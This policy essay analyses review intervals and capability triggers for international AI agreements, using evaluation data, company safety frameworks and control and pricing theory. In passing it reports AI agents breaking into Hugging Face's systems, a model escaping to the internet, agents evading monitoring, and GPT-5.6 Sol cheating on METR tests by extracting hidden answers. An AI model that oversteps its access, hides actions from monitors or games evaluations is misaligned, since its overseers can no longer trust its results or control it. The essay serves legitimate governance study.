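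OpenAI therefore took about three and a half weeks to get from a suspicion to a determination. In the meantime, it paused any activity involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, which removed part of the response lag. The requirements covered isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

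A precaution has a drawback because it replaces a measured threshold with a judgement about whether a company can rule something out. That judgement depends partly on how hard the company looks and how much doubt it will tolerate. Two companies with equally capable models could easily reach different conclusions, and outsiders would struggle to tell which was right. OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate Astra before its release. This helps, but the company still made the determination itself.

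Google has tried to reduce this problem by setting an alert threshold below the dangerous level. In 2025 it found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the capability threshold. It responded by testing more often and bringing forward work on safeguards. An early warning gives a company time to prepare without having to claim that a model is already dangerous.

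None of the crossings in the table kept a model off the market. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, two days after the designation, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. The thresholds did lead to new safeguards, which were expensive and might have prevented serious misuse. The companies were willing to declare a crossing as a precaution partly because the consequence was manageable. Had they faced a six-month halt, they would probably have demanded much better evidence first. European governments hesitated for years to use snapback against Iran, probably for a similar reason.

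Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at Critical, the highest level, also needs them during development. OpenAI could meet this stricter condition for Astra by improving its security, at least in its own judgement.

The same version also lets OpenAI reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause resembles Article 25 of the 1936 naval treaty, except that the treaty's parties had to negotiate first and OpenAI does not have to consult anyone.

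### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a stronger trigger than any of these. If a model became too capable for the safeguards Anthropic had ready, the company would pause development until it had adequate ones. Anthropic never had to pause, because it introduced its stricter safeguards in time for Claude Opus 4.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

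The new policy relies more on scheduled reviews. Anthropic gave up its firmest obligation and promised instead to report more often, publishing reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, together with a plan for improving its safeguards. The United States and Mexico also moved from triggers to reviews in Minute 334, but they agreed on a deeper cut at the same time.

Kaplan's argument is partly persuasive. If one company stops and its rivals carry on, the world may face much the same danger with a less careful company in the lead. A pledge that a company would abandon under pressure also gives the public false confidence, so it may be better to state the real conditions openly. Still, the competition that Anthropic cited was foreseeable when it made the pledge in 2023. The episode suggests that a company's promise to stop is least reliable when stopping would do it the most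 harm. A pledge that took effect only if competitors made the same one would be easier to keep, but somebody would have to organise it and check that everyone complied.

### Pauses after incidents and after a threshold

OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026, mostly after things had gone wrong. In July, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The preliminary finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level came between these incidents.

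| Pause | What preceded it | What OpenAI stopped | Length or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early August** | Possible crossing of a threshold | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | Meeting those requirements |
| **Announced 18 August** | Hugging Face incident and possible crossing | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| **September** | Internet access by a research model | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |

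The August announcement does not fit neatly into either group. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, and treats them as separate developments. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) emphasises the escape of an unreleased model from its sandbox, the closed environment in which a company tests a model. Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a threshold alone might not have produced this pause. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on models meant for release, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives its length as two weeks.

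OpenAI paused training in September because of security concerns. It fixed its security and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the 11-day pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, according to company statements quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and restricted its networks before restarting.

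This pause was useful because OpenAI found weaknesses it had not known about and had time to repair them. It was also broader than the pause that followed the threshold, and reasonably so, because an escape casts doubt on the protection around every model in the same research environment, while a finding about one model's abilities calls for better protection around that model. An incident also leaves less to argue about, since nobody needs to estimate whether a model could escape after one has.

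Laurens and colleagues' theory that states revise treaties when events contradict their expectations may apply here too. OpenAI had expected Astra to be more capable than its predecessors and had a procedure ready, but presumably it had not expected its own agents to attack another company. Waiting for incidents is dangerous, however, if the first serious one could cause irreversible harm. The September incident was limited and OpenAI contained it, so the company could learn from it without major damage.

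OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume training, and nobody outside the company had to confirm that the conditions for doing so were in place. On the southern bluefin commission, by contrast, scientists from several countries check the data before the catch limit changes. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

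Three pauses at one company within two months are weak evidence for a general rule. But they show that a developer can stop and restart frontier training within weeks, which weakens the objection that such pauses are impractical. They provide little evidence on whether a company would stop for six months, or whether its competitors would also stop.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

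Governments have also made plans for incidents. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a scheduled dialogue about AI and on a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) devotes two sentences to the dialogue and one to the channel. The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits, and the next exchange would be in November. (The US government calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI.)

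The US-China incident channel looks like an event trigger, but its published terms don't specify what event would trigger it. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Before the summit, the US had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is unclear what notice each side would give the other. Neither government has said who would decide whether an incident was serious enough to require contact, or how quickly that contact would have to be made.

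A vague definition is sometimes reasonable. A list of AI incidents written in 2026 could miss the one that matters in 2027, just as WHO's old list of diseases could miss a new disease. But WHO's current rules give governments questions to answer and a deadline. The US–China arrangement leaves it unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would have required a call to Beijing, and each government could decide that an embarrassing incident at one of its own companies did not qualify. The 1944 water treaty left the same gap by not defining "extraordinary drought".

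The two governments talked about AI in November, though it is unclear whether they held the promised exchange as a separate meeting. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge of them. He presented the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings between two competitors.

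Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they announced no breakthrough, though by the Chinese account they pledged more cooperation on AI. Xi called for better communication on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither article describes a separate session of the dialogue. The leaders' conversation may have served as the November exchange, or officials may have met without publicity.

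The firmest reported result concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. It could reduce the danger of an accidental war if both armed forces follow it. But it has no review date, and the public has only Bessent's description of what counts as a major operation.

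### The US refusal to slow down

The US government has rejected slower development as a goal. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed that the United States led China by at least a year and said that a country in the lead does not "open it up" to the other side.

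This second point may be as much of an obstacle as the first. Two countries can share a trigger only if both can see the indicator. The US and Mexico could share one because the level of Lake Mead is public. The most informative indicators for AI are test results on unreleased models, and a government that wants to protect a lead has good reason to keep those results secret. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen talks, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, so the two governments were tightening controls on each other while discussing cooperation.

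The administration also opposes international rules in principle. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, as saying dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", although he also said the country should watch the technology carefully.

Trump's position had shifted somewhat by 20 November, when he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. He gave no date for negotiating the guardrails and did not say what they would restrict. Guardrails need not slow anything down, so he could carry out this plan without abandoning his September refusal. Still, the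 announcement suggests that the refusal was not fixed.

In the United States, the administration has relied on a voluntary accord with six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce internal controls. The controls are meant to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, a problem OpenAI had in July and September.

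Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date, the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. An outside auditor could provide some of the checking that was missing when OpenAI restarted its training in October. But the published milestones include no capability threshold at which a company would have to do more, and no penalty for missing a date.

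## Delay and measurement error when AI capabilities double every few months

An AI agreement with capability thresholds would require checks on whether models had crossed them. If the checks are too far apart, models can get well past a threshold before anybody finds out. If the checks are inaccurate, the parties may respond to a crossing that has not happened or miss one that has. Negotiators can estimate the size of both problems with fairly simple arithmetic.

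### How far capabilities grow between reviews

Suppose the parties hold a review every T months, and an indicator of some AI capability crosses a threshold between two reviews. If the crossing is equally likely at any point in the interval, the average wait until the next review is T/2 months. If the indicator doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(w/d) during a wait of w months.

A reasonable value for d is four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, had reached nearly the same figure in May. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 4.2 months for software tasks at an 80 per cent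 success rate, or 4 months with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview included.

| Time between reviews | Average wait | Doublings during an average wait | Growth during an average wait | Growth during the longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Five years** | 30 months | 7.5 | 181-fold | 32,768-fold |
| **One year** | 6 months | 1.5 | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| **Three months** | 1.5 months | 0.4 | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |

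If a model crossed a threshold set at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, the best models would on average be handling tasks of about 360 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work, by the next five-yearly review. With quarterly reviews, they would on average be handling tasks of about two hours and 36 minutes by the next review.

The growth during a wait of average length also understates the average growth, because long waits raise the average much more than short waits lower it. Across all possible crossing dates, growth before the next review averages 3.4-fold with yearly reviews and more than 3,000-fold with five-yearly ones.

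The five-year figures illustrate the formula and are not a forecast. Anthropic accepts that the exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves, which flatten as returns diminish, and that a shortage of chips or electricity could slow progress. It considers a stall unlikely, but it sells these models and is not a neutral forecaster. The two estimates of d are not independent, because AISI fitted its software figure to results from METR, and Anthropic's examples probably come from the same tests. Anthropic's examples also grow at an uneven rate. They go from four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that, which implies a doubling every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second.

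The case against relying on five-yearly reviews holds even if growth is much slower. With the older doubling time of seven months, the indicator would still grow about 20-fold during the average wait for a review. By comparison, a wasted five-year cycle under the Paris Agreement adds around 0.1°C to peak warming. Yearly reviews are harder to dismiss, since with a seven-month doubling time the indicator would double less than once during the average wait.

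The formula also doesn't measure how much more dangerous a model has become. Doubling a model's time horizon from two hours to four may not affect whether it can help build a biological weapon, while a smaller increase elsewhere could matter a great deal. The parties would have to judge the danger separately for each threshold.

### Why no interval stays right for long

AISI's estimates for hacking skills show how quickly d itself can change. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months, and the UK government publicised that rate. By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months. Then Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. When it published these results, AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth.

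The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, so the revision did not depend on one unusual model. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that another group, Lyptus Research, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus used a 50 per cent success rate and different tests, so some disagreement is normal, but a treaty drafter would have had to pick one of these numbers.

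Suppose negotiators in November 2025 had agreed to test models every eight months, so that cyber abilities would at most double between tests. By the February estimate, those abilities would have grown 3.3-fold in that time. Correcting the interval might have required an amendment, and many treaties are never amended. A maximum interval, like the Montreal Protocol's four years, is safer than a fixed one, but an AI agreement would need a much shorter maximum and probably an easy way to shorten it further.

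### From a reading to a binding obligation

The response lag includes more than the wait for a review, and the table below adds the other parts for four hypothetical designs, again with a doubling time of four months. If the parties negotiate the response, the total includes an assumed six months for assessment and decision and another six before the obligation binds. This is quick for a treaty, since the Montreal parties' fastest round of CFC cuts took about two years. If the parties agreed on the response beforehand, the total includes one month for a determination and one for compliance.

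| Design | Average wait | Assessment and decision | Time to take effect | Total lag | Growth of the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yearly review, response negotiated** | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 18 months | 23-fold |
| **Quarterly review, response negotiated** | 1.5 months | 6 months | 6 months | 13.5 months | 10-fold |
| **Yearly test, response agreed beforehand** | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month | 8 months | 4-fold |
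| **Quarterly test, response agreed beforehand** | 1.5 months | 1 month | 1 month | 3.5 months | 1.8-fold |

Agreeing on the response beforehand saves ten months, while checking every quarter instead of every year saves 4.5. A trigger that depends on a yearly test would produce a response sooner than a quarterly conference that has to negotiate each one. The one-month allowances are optimistic, though not absurd. OpenAI took about three and a half weeks to get from suspicion to a determination about Astra, and the Iran snapback took 30 days once governments decided to use it. Governments that disputed a reading would take longer.

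An event trigger can take effect only once testing detects the event. If testers examine models once a year, a model that crosses the threshold goes unnoticed for six months on average, as it would under a yearly review. Unlike a lake's water level, which changes every day, a model's abilities change mainly when its developer trains or updates it, so testers could examine each new model before release instead of on a fixed schedule.

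But testing at release isn't enough. After AISI reported on Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in training. AISI tested it on two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack over many steps. The new checkpoint completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. A treaty that required only one test per named model would have missed this improvement.

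Testers can also find an ability late because they did not let the model work for long enough. In its main set of cyber tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the short pieces of text a model reads and writes). The limit keeps results comparable over the years, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what frontier models can do. On the cyber ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably still improve beyond that. An agreement would therefore have to specify a token limit along with the threshold, and revise both as longer runs became cheaper.

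### When models outgrow the test

Unlike Lake Mead's gauge, which can record any level the reservoir is likely to reach, a test of AI models cannot measure a time horizon much longer than its longest tasks. The longest task in AISI's main cyber set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth as well after AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

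METR has the same problem with software tasks. According to Anthropic, METR estimated that Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours and said this was near the most it could measure without new tasks. If an agreement had set a threshold of 24 hours in 2026, the best available tests could not have reliably shown whether a model had crossed it.

Testers can write longer tasks as models improve, but longer tasks take more work to calibrate because someone has to time skilled people doing them. If ten new tasks each take a month of full-time work, or 160 hours, and three experts attempt each one, calibration takes 4,800 hours. That is two and a half years of one person's time, although several people could work in parallel. If AI capabilities double every four months, staying ahead of them for each extra year requires tasks eight times as long. AISI has already had to rely on estimates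 for most of its tasks. It timed experts on a little over a third of them and has only a few timings for the six longest.

A time horizon is a poor choice as the only indicator in a treaty meant to last ten years. The southern bluefin commission weakened its formula by cutting the budget for tagging young fish, but an AI test would become less useful as models improved, even with full funding.

### One model with three readings

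In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates. The model often cheated, which by METR's definition includes exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods the task forbids. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

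| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Above a 24-hour threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **As failure** (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| **Leave those attempts out** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| **As success** | More than 270 hours | – | Yes |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

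If an agreement imposed new duties at 24 hours, the scoring rule would decide whether they applied to this model. Counting a cheating attempt as a success credits the model with solving a problem it avoided, but counting it as a failure ignores that the model might have been able to solve the problem honestly. Under METR's standard method, a developer could get a lower reading because its model cheats more, even though cheating is itself a reason for concern. Drafters could settle the rule in advance, but models may find ways to cheat that fall outside the drafters' definition. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

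METR ultimately used its judgement to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. This was sensible, but a trigger based on the time horizon alone would have excluded this evidence. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A treaty body would need the right to publish its determinations even if the developer objected.

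Measurements are uncertain even when cheating is not the main problem. METR estimated the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that interval is 4.7 times the bottom, a gap of 2.2 doublings, or about nine months of progress at the current rate. For GPT-5.6 Sol under the standard method, the interval spans a full year of progress. Because the capability grows so quickly, an error that would be intolerable in measuring a reservoir shifts the apparent date of a threshold crossing by only several months, but frequent testing is supposed to remove a delay of about that length.

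### False alarms and missed crossings

Take a model whose true time horizon is 16 hours, under an agreement with a threshold of 24. Suppose the test has a 95 per cent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, a spread between those of the two OpenAI models. If errors are proportional, so that a reading is as likely to be double the true value as half of it, the logarithm of the reading roughly follows a normal distribution. A 95 per cent interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is:

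ln(55 / 8.5) / 3.92 = 0.476

The threshold is ln(24/16) = 0.405 above the true value, or 0.85 standard deviations. A single reading will exceed it by chance about 20 per cent of the time. (This interval extends further above 16 hours than below it, even on a logarithmic scale. Using only the upper half to estimate the error raises the chance to about 26 per cent.)

The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of developers. If five companies each have a model at 16 hours and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 67 per cent.

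Requiring two readings above the threshold would cut the chance of a false alarm for one model to about 4 per cent, if the readings are independent. But a second test three months later gives the frontier time to advance 1.7-fold, and the parties would also miss more real crossings. A model with a true horizon of 32 hours falls short of the threshold 27 per cent of the time on a single test, but falls short on at least one of two tests 47 per cent of the time.

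The 4 per cent figure is also too optimistic, because two tests of AI models are rarely independent. If both use the same few long tasks, and one is easier than its designers thought, both readings will be too high. If the two tests share half of the variance in their errors, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 9 per cent. A second laboratory with its own tasks would help more than repeating the first test, and the two laboratories could work at the same time, which would avoid most of the delay.

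The parties may do better to tolerate some false alarms. When the frontier doubles every four months, it takes only about ten weeks to advance from 16 hours to 24. A false alarm at 16 hours would therefore impose the safeguards about ten weeks early, on a model that newer ones would soon overtake. That does little harm if the response is better security or closer monitoring. A long halt would do much more harm, and developers would then have good reason to insist on a second measurement. This argument depends on continued growth. If progress stalled at 16 hours, a false alarm could leave a company under obligations it should not have until someone corrected the error.

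### What control theory adds

Engineers have studied a simpler version of the choice between scheduled reviews and event triggers. In *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, Åström and Bernhardsson (1999) consider a controller that has to keep a randomly drifting quantity close to zero. The drift is a continuous random walk, so after a time t without correction, the expected squared deviation from zero is t.

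If a periodic controller resets the quantity to zero at intervals of h, the expected squared deviation grows from 0 to h between resets and averages h/2. An event-based controller monitors the quantity continuously and resets it only when it reaches a distance D from zero in either direction. Its resets are D² apart on average, and the average squared deviation is D²/6. If both controllers act equally often, D² equals h, so the event-based controller's average squared deviation is h/6, one third of the periodic controller's.

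The difference arises because the periodic controller sometimes acts when almost nothing has happened and sometimes acts after the quantity has already drifted far. The advantage is larger over a more conventional periodic controller, which applies a steady correction between readings instead of an instant reset and would have to sample 4.7 times as often to achieve the same error as the event-based controller. Åström and Bernhardsson also found that, with infrequent sampling, event-based control does even better for unstable systems, which move away from zero faster the further they get.

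This supports triggers, but only for part of the problem. The model counts how often the controller acts and assumes that it can measure continuously, or at least very frequently, whereas testing AI is slow and expensive. The result therefore suggests that parties who test often can change their obligations less often, but it gives them no reason to test less.

The advantage also shrinks if the controller must wait a minimum time between actions. In *Event-Based Control over Networks*, Henningsson and Cervin (2006) compared an event-based controller under this limit with a periodic controller that acted at exactly the minimum interval. The event-based controller typically reduced the error by about 20 per cent and waited about 60 per cent longer between actions. If it only had to match the periodic controller's error, it could wait 2.8 times as long. Governments would probably want such a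 minimum, since companies cannot change their security every week. On these numbers, the main benefit of event triggers would then be fewer changes of obligation.

Henningsson and Cervin also warn that a badly designed event-based system may be more sensitive to delays. An unexpected delay between the sensor and the device that acts on its signal can stop the system from producing further events. A treaty could fail in a similar way if it required action only at the moment a model crossed a threshold and a dispute delayed the report of that crossing. Drafters can avoid this by making the obligation apply for as long as the model is above the threshold.

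The comparison with treaties also fails in a more basic way. The controller resets the quantity to zero, but an agreement can't easily remove an ability from a model people have already downloaded, though new safeguards limit how people use it. The engineers' quantity also moves both up and down, while the best AI models mostly improve. If they improved at a constant rate, the parties could calculate when models would cross each threshold and schedule reviews for those dates. The trigger is useful because progress is uneven, as AISI found with its two trends.

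### What pricing theory adds

Economists have extended the problem to cases where observation costs money. *Optimal price setting with observation and menu costs* (Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, 2010) models a firm that wants to keep its price close to an ideal price that moves at random. The firm loses B times the square of the gap between the two prices. It pays φ each time it investigates the ideal price and ψ each time it changes its own. The parameter σ measures how much the ideal price tends to move.

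If reviewing its price costs the firm money but changing it is free, the firm does best to review at equal intervals of about √(2φ/(Bσ²)) and change the price every time. The formula implies that the firm should review twice as often if the ideal price becomes twice as volatile, and half as often if the cost of a review quadruples. If changing the price costs money but reviewing it is free, the firm does best to watch continuously and change its price when the gap from the ideal price reaches about (6σ²ψ/B)^(1/4).

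With both costs, the best rule is a mixture. The firm looks from time to time and changes its price only if the gap has passed a threshold. Otherwise it leaves the price alone, and the time until its next look is roughly:

longest interval − (gap / σ)²

Suppose the longest interval is 12 months, and the firm finds a gap as large as the typical movement over three months. It should then look again after nine months, because the price is more likely to cross the threshold soon.

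Surveys of real firms show the same broad pattern. The median firm in the euro area reviewed its prices 2.7 times a year and changed them once. About 43 per cent of firms reviewed prices at least four times a year, but only 14 per cent changed them that often. Alvarez and colleagues caution that the exact frequencies are unreliable because many of the surveys offered coarse categories. The surveys do not show that firms review their prices sooner when they are near a threshold.

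Good tests of AI systems are expensive, and new obligations under an AI agreement would disrupt companies and governments. The model therefore supports regular testing with a threshold for action, and more frequent testing as AI systems approach the threshold. The Colorado River schedule and the tuna formula combined regular checks with thresholds, but the checks ran on the same dates however close the indicator was to a threshold. Google came closer to this approach when it increased its testing after Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert level.

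There are three reasons not to apply the pricing rule directly. A firm decides for itself when to look and what to do, whereas the parties to a treaty may disagree about both. The firm also learns the exact ideal price when it pays to look, while METR's three readings show that AI testing is far less precise. Finally, the model assumes that a price that is too high is as bad as one that is too low by the same amount, but safeguards that are too weak might allow irreversible harm, while overly strict ones mostly waste money and delay useful products. That difference justifies acting earlier than the formula indicates.

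The simple rule also assumes that the ideal price has no upward trend. When Alvarez and colleagues added inflation, they found that a strong enough trend makes it worthwhile to raise prices between reviews without gathering new information. AI capability has a very strong upward trend, so this version may be the better comparison. It would favour some obligations that tighten on fixed dates even when no new test result is available.

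### Cooperation when nobody knows where the danger begins

Even with a precise indicator, the parties would not know what level of capability is dangerous. Laboratory experiments on climate cooperation suggest that this uncertainty can make them less willing to cooperate. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the fear of crossing a known threshold made collective action to avoid it "virtually assured". This held when the severity of the catastrophe was uncertain, but not when the location of the threshold was.

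When the threshold is known, players can see that the group will fail if anyone holds back, so contributing is in each player's own interest as long as the others contribute too. If the threshold could be almost anywhere, one contribution only slightly changes the probability of catastrophe. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that the game then turns back into a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperation but each player does better by leaving the work to others.

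Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that cooperation would succeed if uncertainty about the tipping point's location was below a certain threshold and fail if it was above. Their experiment strongly supported the prediction, with behaviour changing abruptly around the threshold.

The Magdeburg game on pledge and review illustrates where such a line comes from. The number of chips needed to prevent the catastrophe could lie anywhere in a range of 50, and a player who contributed a red chip worth €1 could expect only €0.45 back. If the range had been 20 chips wide, the same chip would have reduced the probability of the €20 loss by 1/20, and the expected return would have been €1.05. Contributing is profitable in that game only if the range is narrower than about 21 chips.

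The larger the potential loss, the more uncertainty there can be before contributing stops being worthwhile. If the catastrophe had cost each player €100, contributing would have been worthwhile with an uncertainty range of up to about 105 chips. Governments that expect an enormous loss from dangerous AI might therefore cooperate even if they are very unsure when the danger begins. Governments that doubt the danger exists would see little reason to join them.

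Even a vague threshold seems to help groups cooperate. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews these experiments, reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing none, but often not enough to avoid the catastrophe. The Paris Agreement's goals are similarly vague. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, attribute the agreement's two temperature limits to deep uncertainty about where dangerous warming begins.

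If an agreement sets its legal threshold at, say, 24 hours, every party knows when the new duties begin, and a clear penalty for ignoring them could give each party a reason to comply regardless of where the danger begins. But the parties still would not know whether a catastrophe becomes possible at 10 hours or at 1,000, and a government that thinks the threshold is far too low may still refuse to sign.

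The experiments also differ from AI in what causes the catastrophe. In the laboratory, only the group's total contribution counts, so generous players can make up for a selfish one. With AI, a single developer might cause a disaster no matter how much restraint the others show. But fewer than a dozen companies train the most capable models, and the members of a small group can watch one another more easily than nearly two hundred countries can.

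## Combining reviews and triggers in an AI agreement, including rules for loosening

Despite these measurement problems, several groups of researchers have proposed agreements on frontier AI, most of which would limit training compute. A limit that suits this year's models may not suit next year's, so an agreement also needs rules for changing the limit. The proposals contain much more detail on imposing limits than on lifting them.

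### What the proposals would limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full draft treaty. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and smaller runs need no permission. Developers may train existing models further, but only up to 10^23 FLOP.

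To make cheating difficult, the agreement requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so a small hidden cluster could do only limited computation.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder "conditional" treaty. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. Public AI safety institutes would test models during training, and governments would have to pause any model the institutes considered an unacceptable risk. The paper does not specify the threshold. The proposals it reviews would start regulation at between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold range.

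Another option is to build the limits into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a tamper-resistant device that would check what an AI chip is doing and could block forbidden work. Governments would agree on the rules and send them to the chips as software updates. No one has yet built a device secure enough for rival governments to trust.

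### How the limits would change

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a technical body proposes new thresholds, and an Executive Council can veto them. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus. If they disagree, the old threshold stays. This prevents either country from lifting the ban alone, but it also lets either block a stricter threshold.

The draft makes an exception for emergencies. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it. The technical body can also order a pause in a training run, or in a class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour.

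The 30-day limit is a weakness because a government whose companies would suffer from a stricter threshold could wait a month for it to lapse. The emergency threshold would be more effective if it stayed in force until both countries agreed to remove it, but then one official could impose indefinite limits on two great powers, which neither is likely to accept.

The draft also requires a review conference every three years, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this interval may need to be shorter. The interval matters less than it would in the Paris Agreement, because the technical body can propose new thresholds at any time.

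Scholefield and colleagues leave revision of the threshold to the safety institutes and set no interval. Among the proposals they review, one has governments meet at least once a year in Geneva, and another recommends revising thresholds as often as "every couple of months". In their own provisions, they do not specify what happens if American and Chinese experts disagree about a model, when a paused developer may resume, or how the treaty can be ended or a country can withdraw. They offer recommendations rather than a finished text, but negotiators would have to fill these gaps before any government could sign.

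The chip proposal has the strictest default. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, all the major governments in charge must sign each update, and each update expires after a set time, such as three months. If they cannot agree on the next one, the chips lock down. One government could then threaten to shut down the whole industry by refusing to sign, so Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the current rules.

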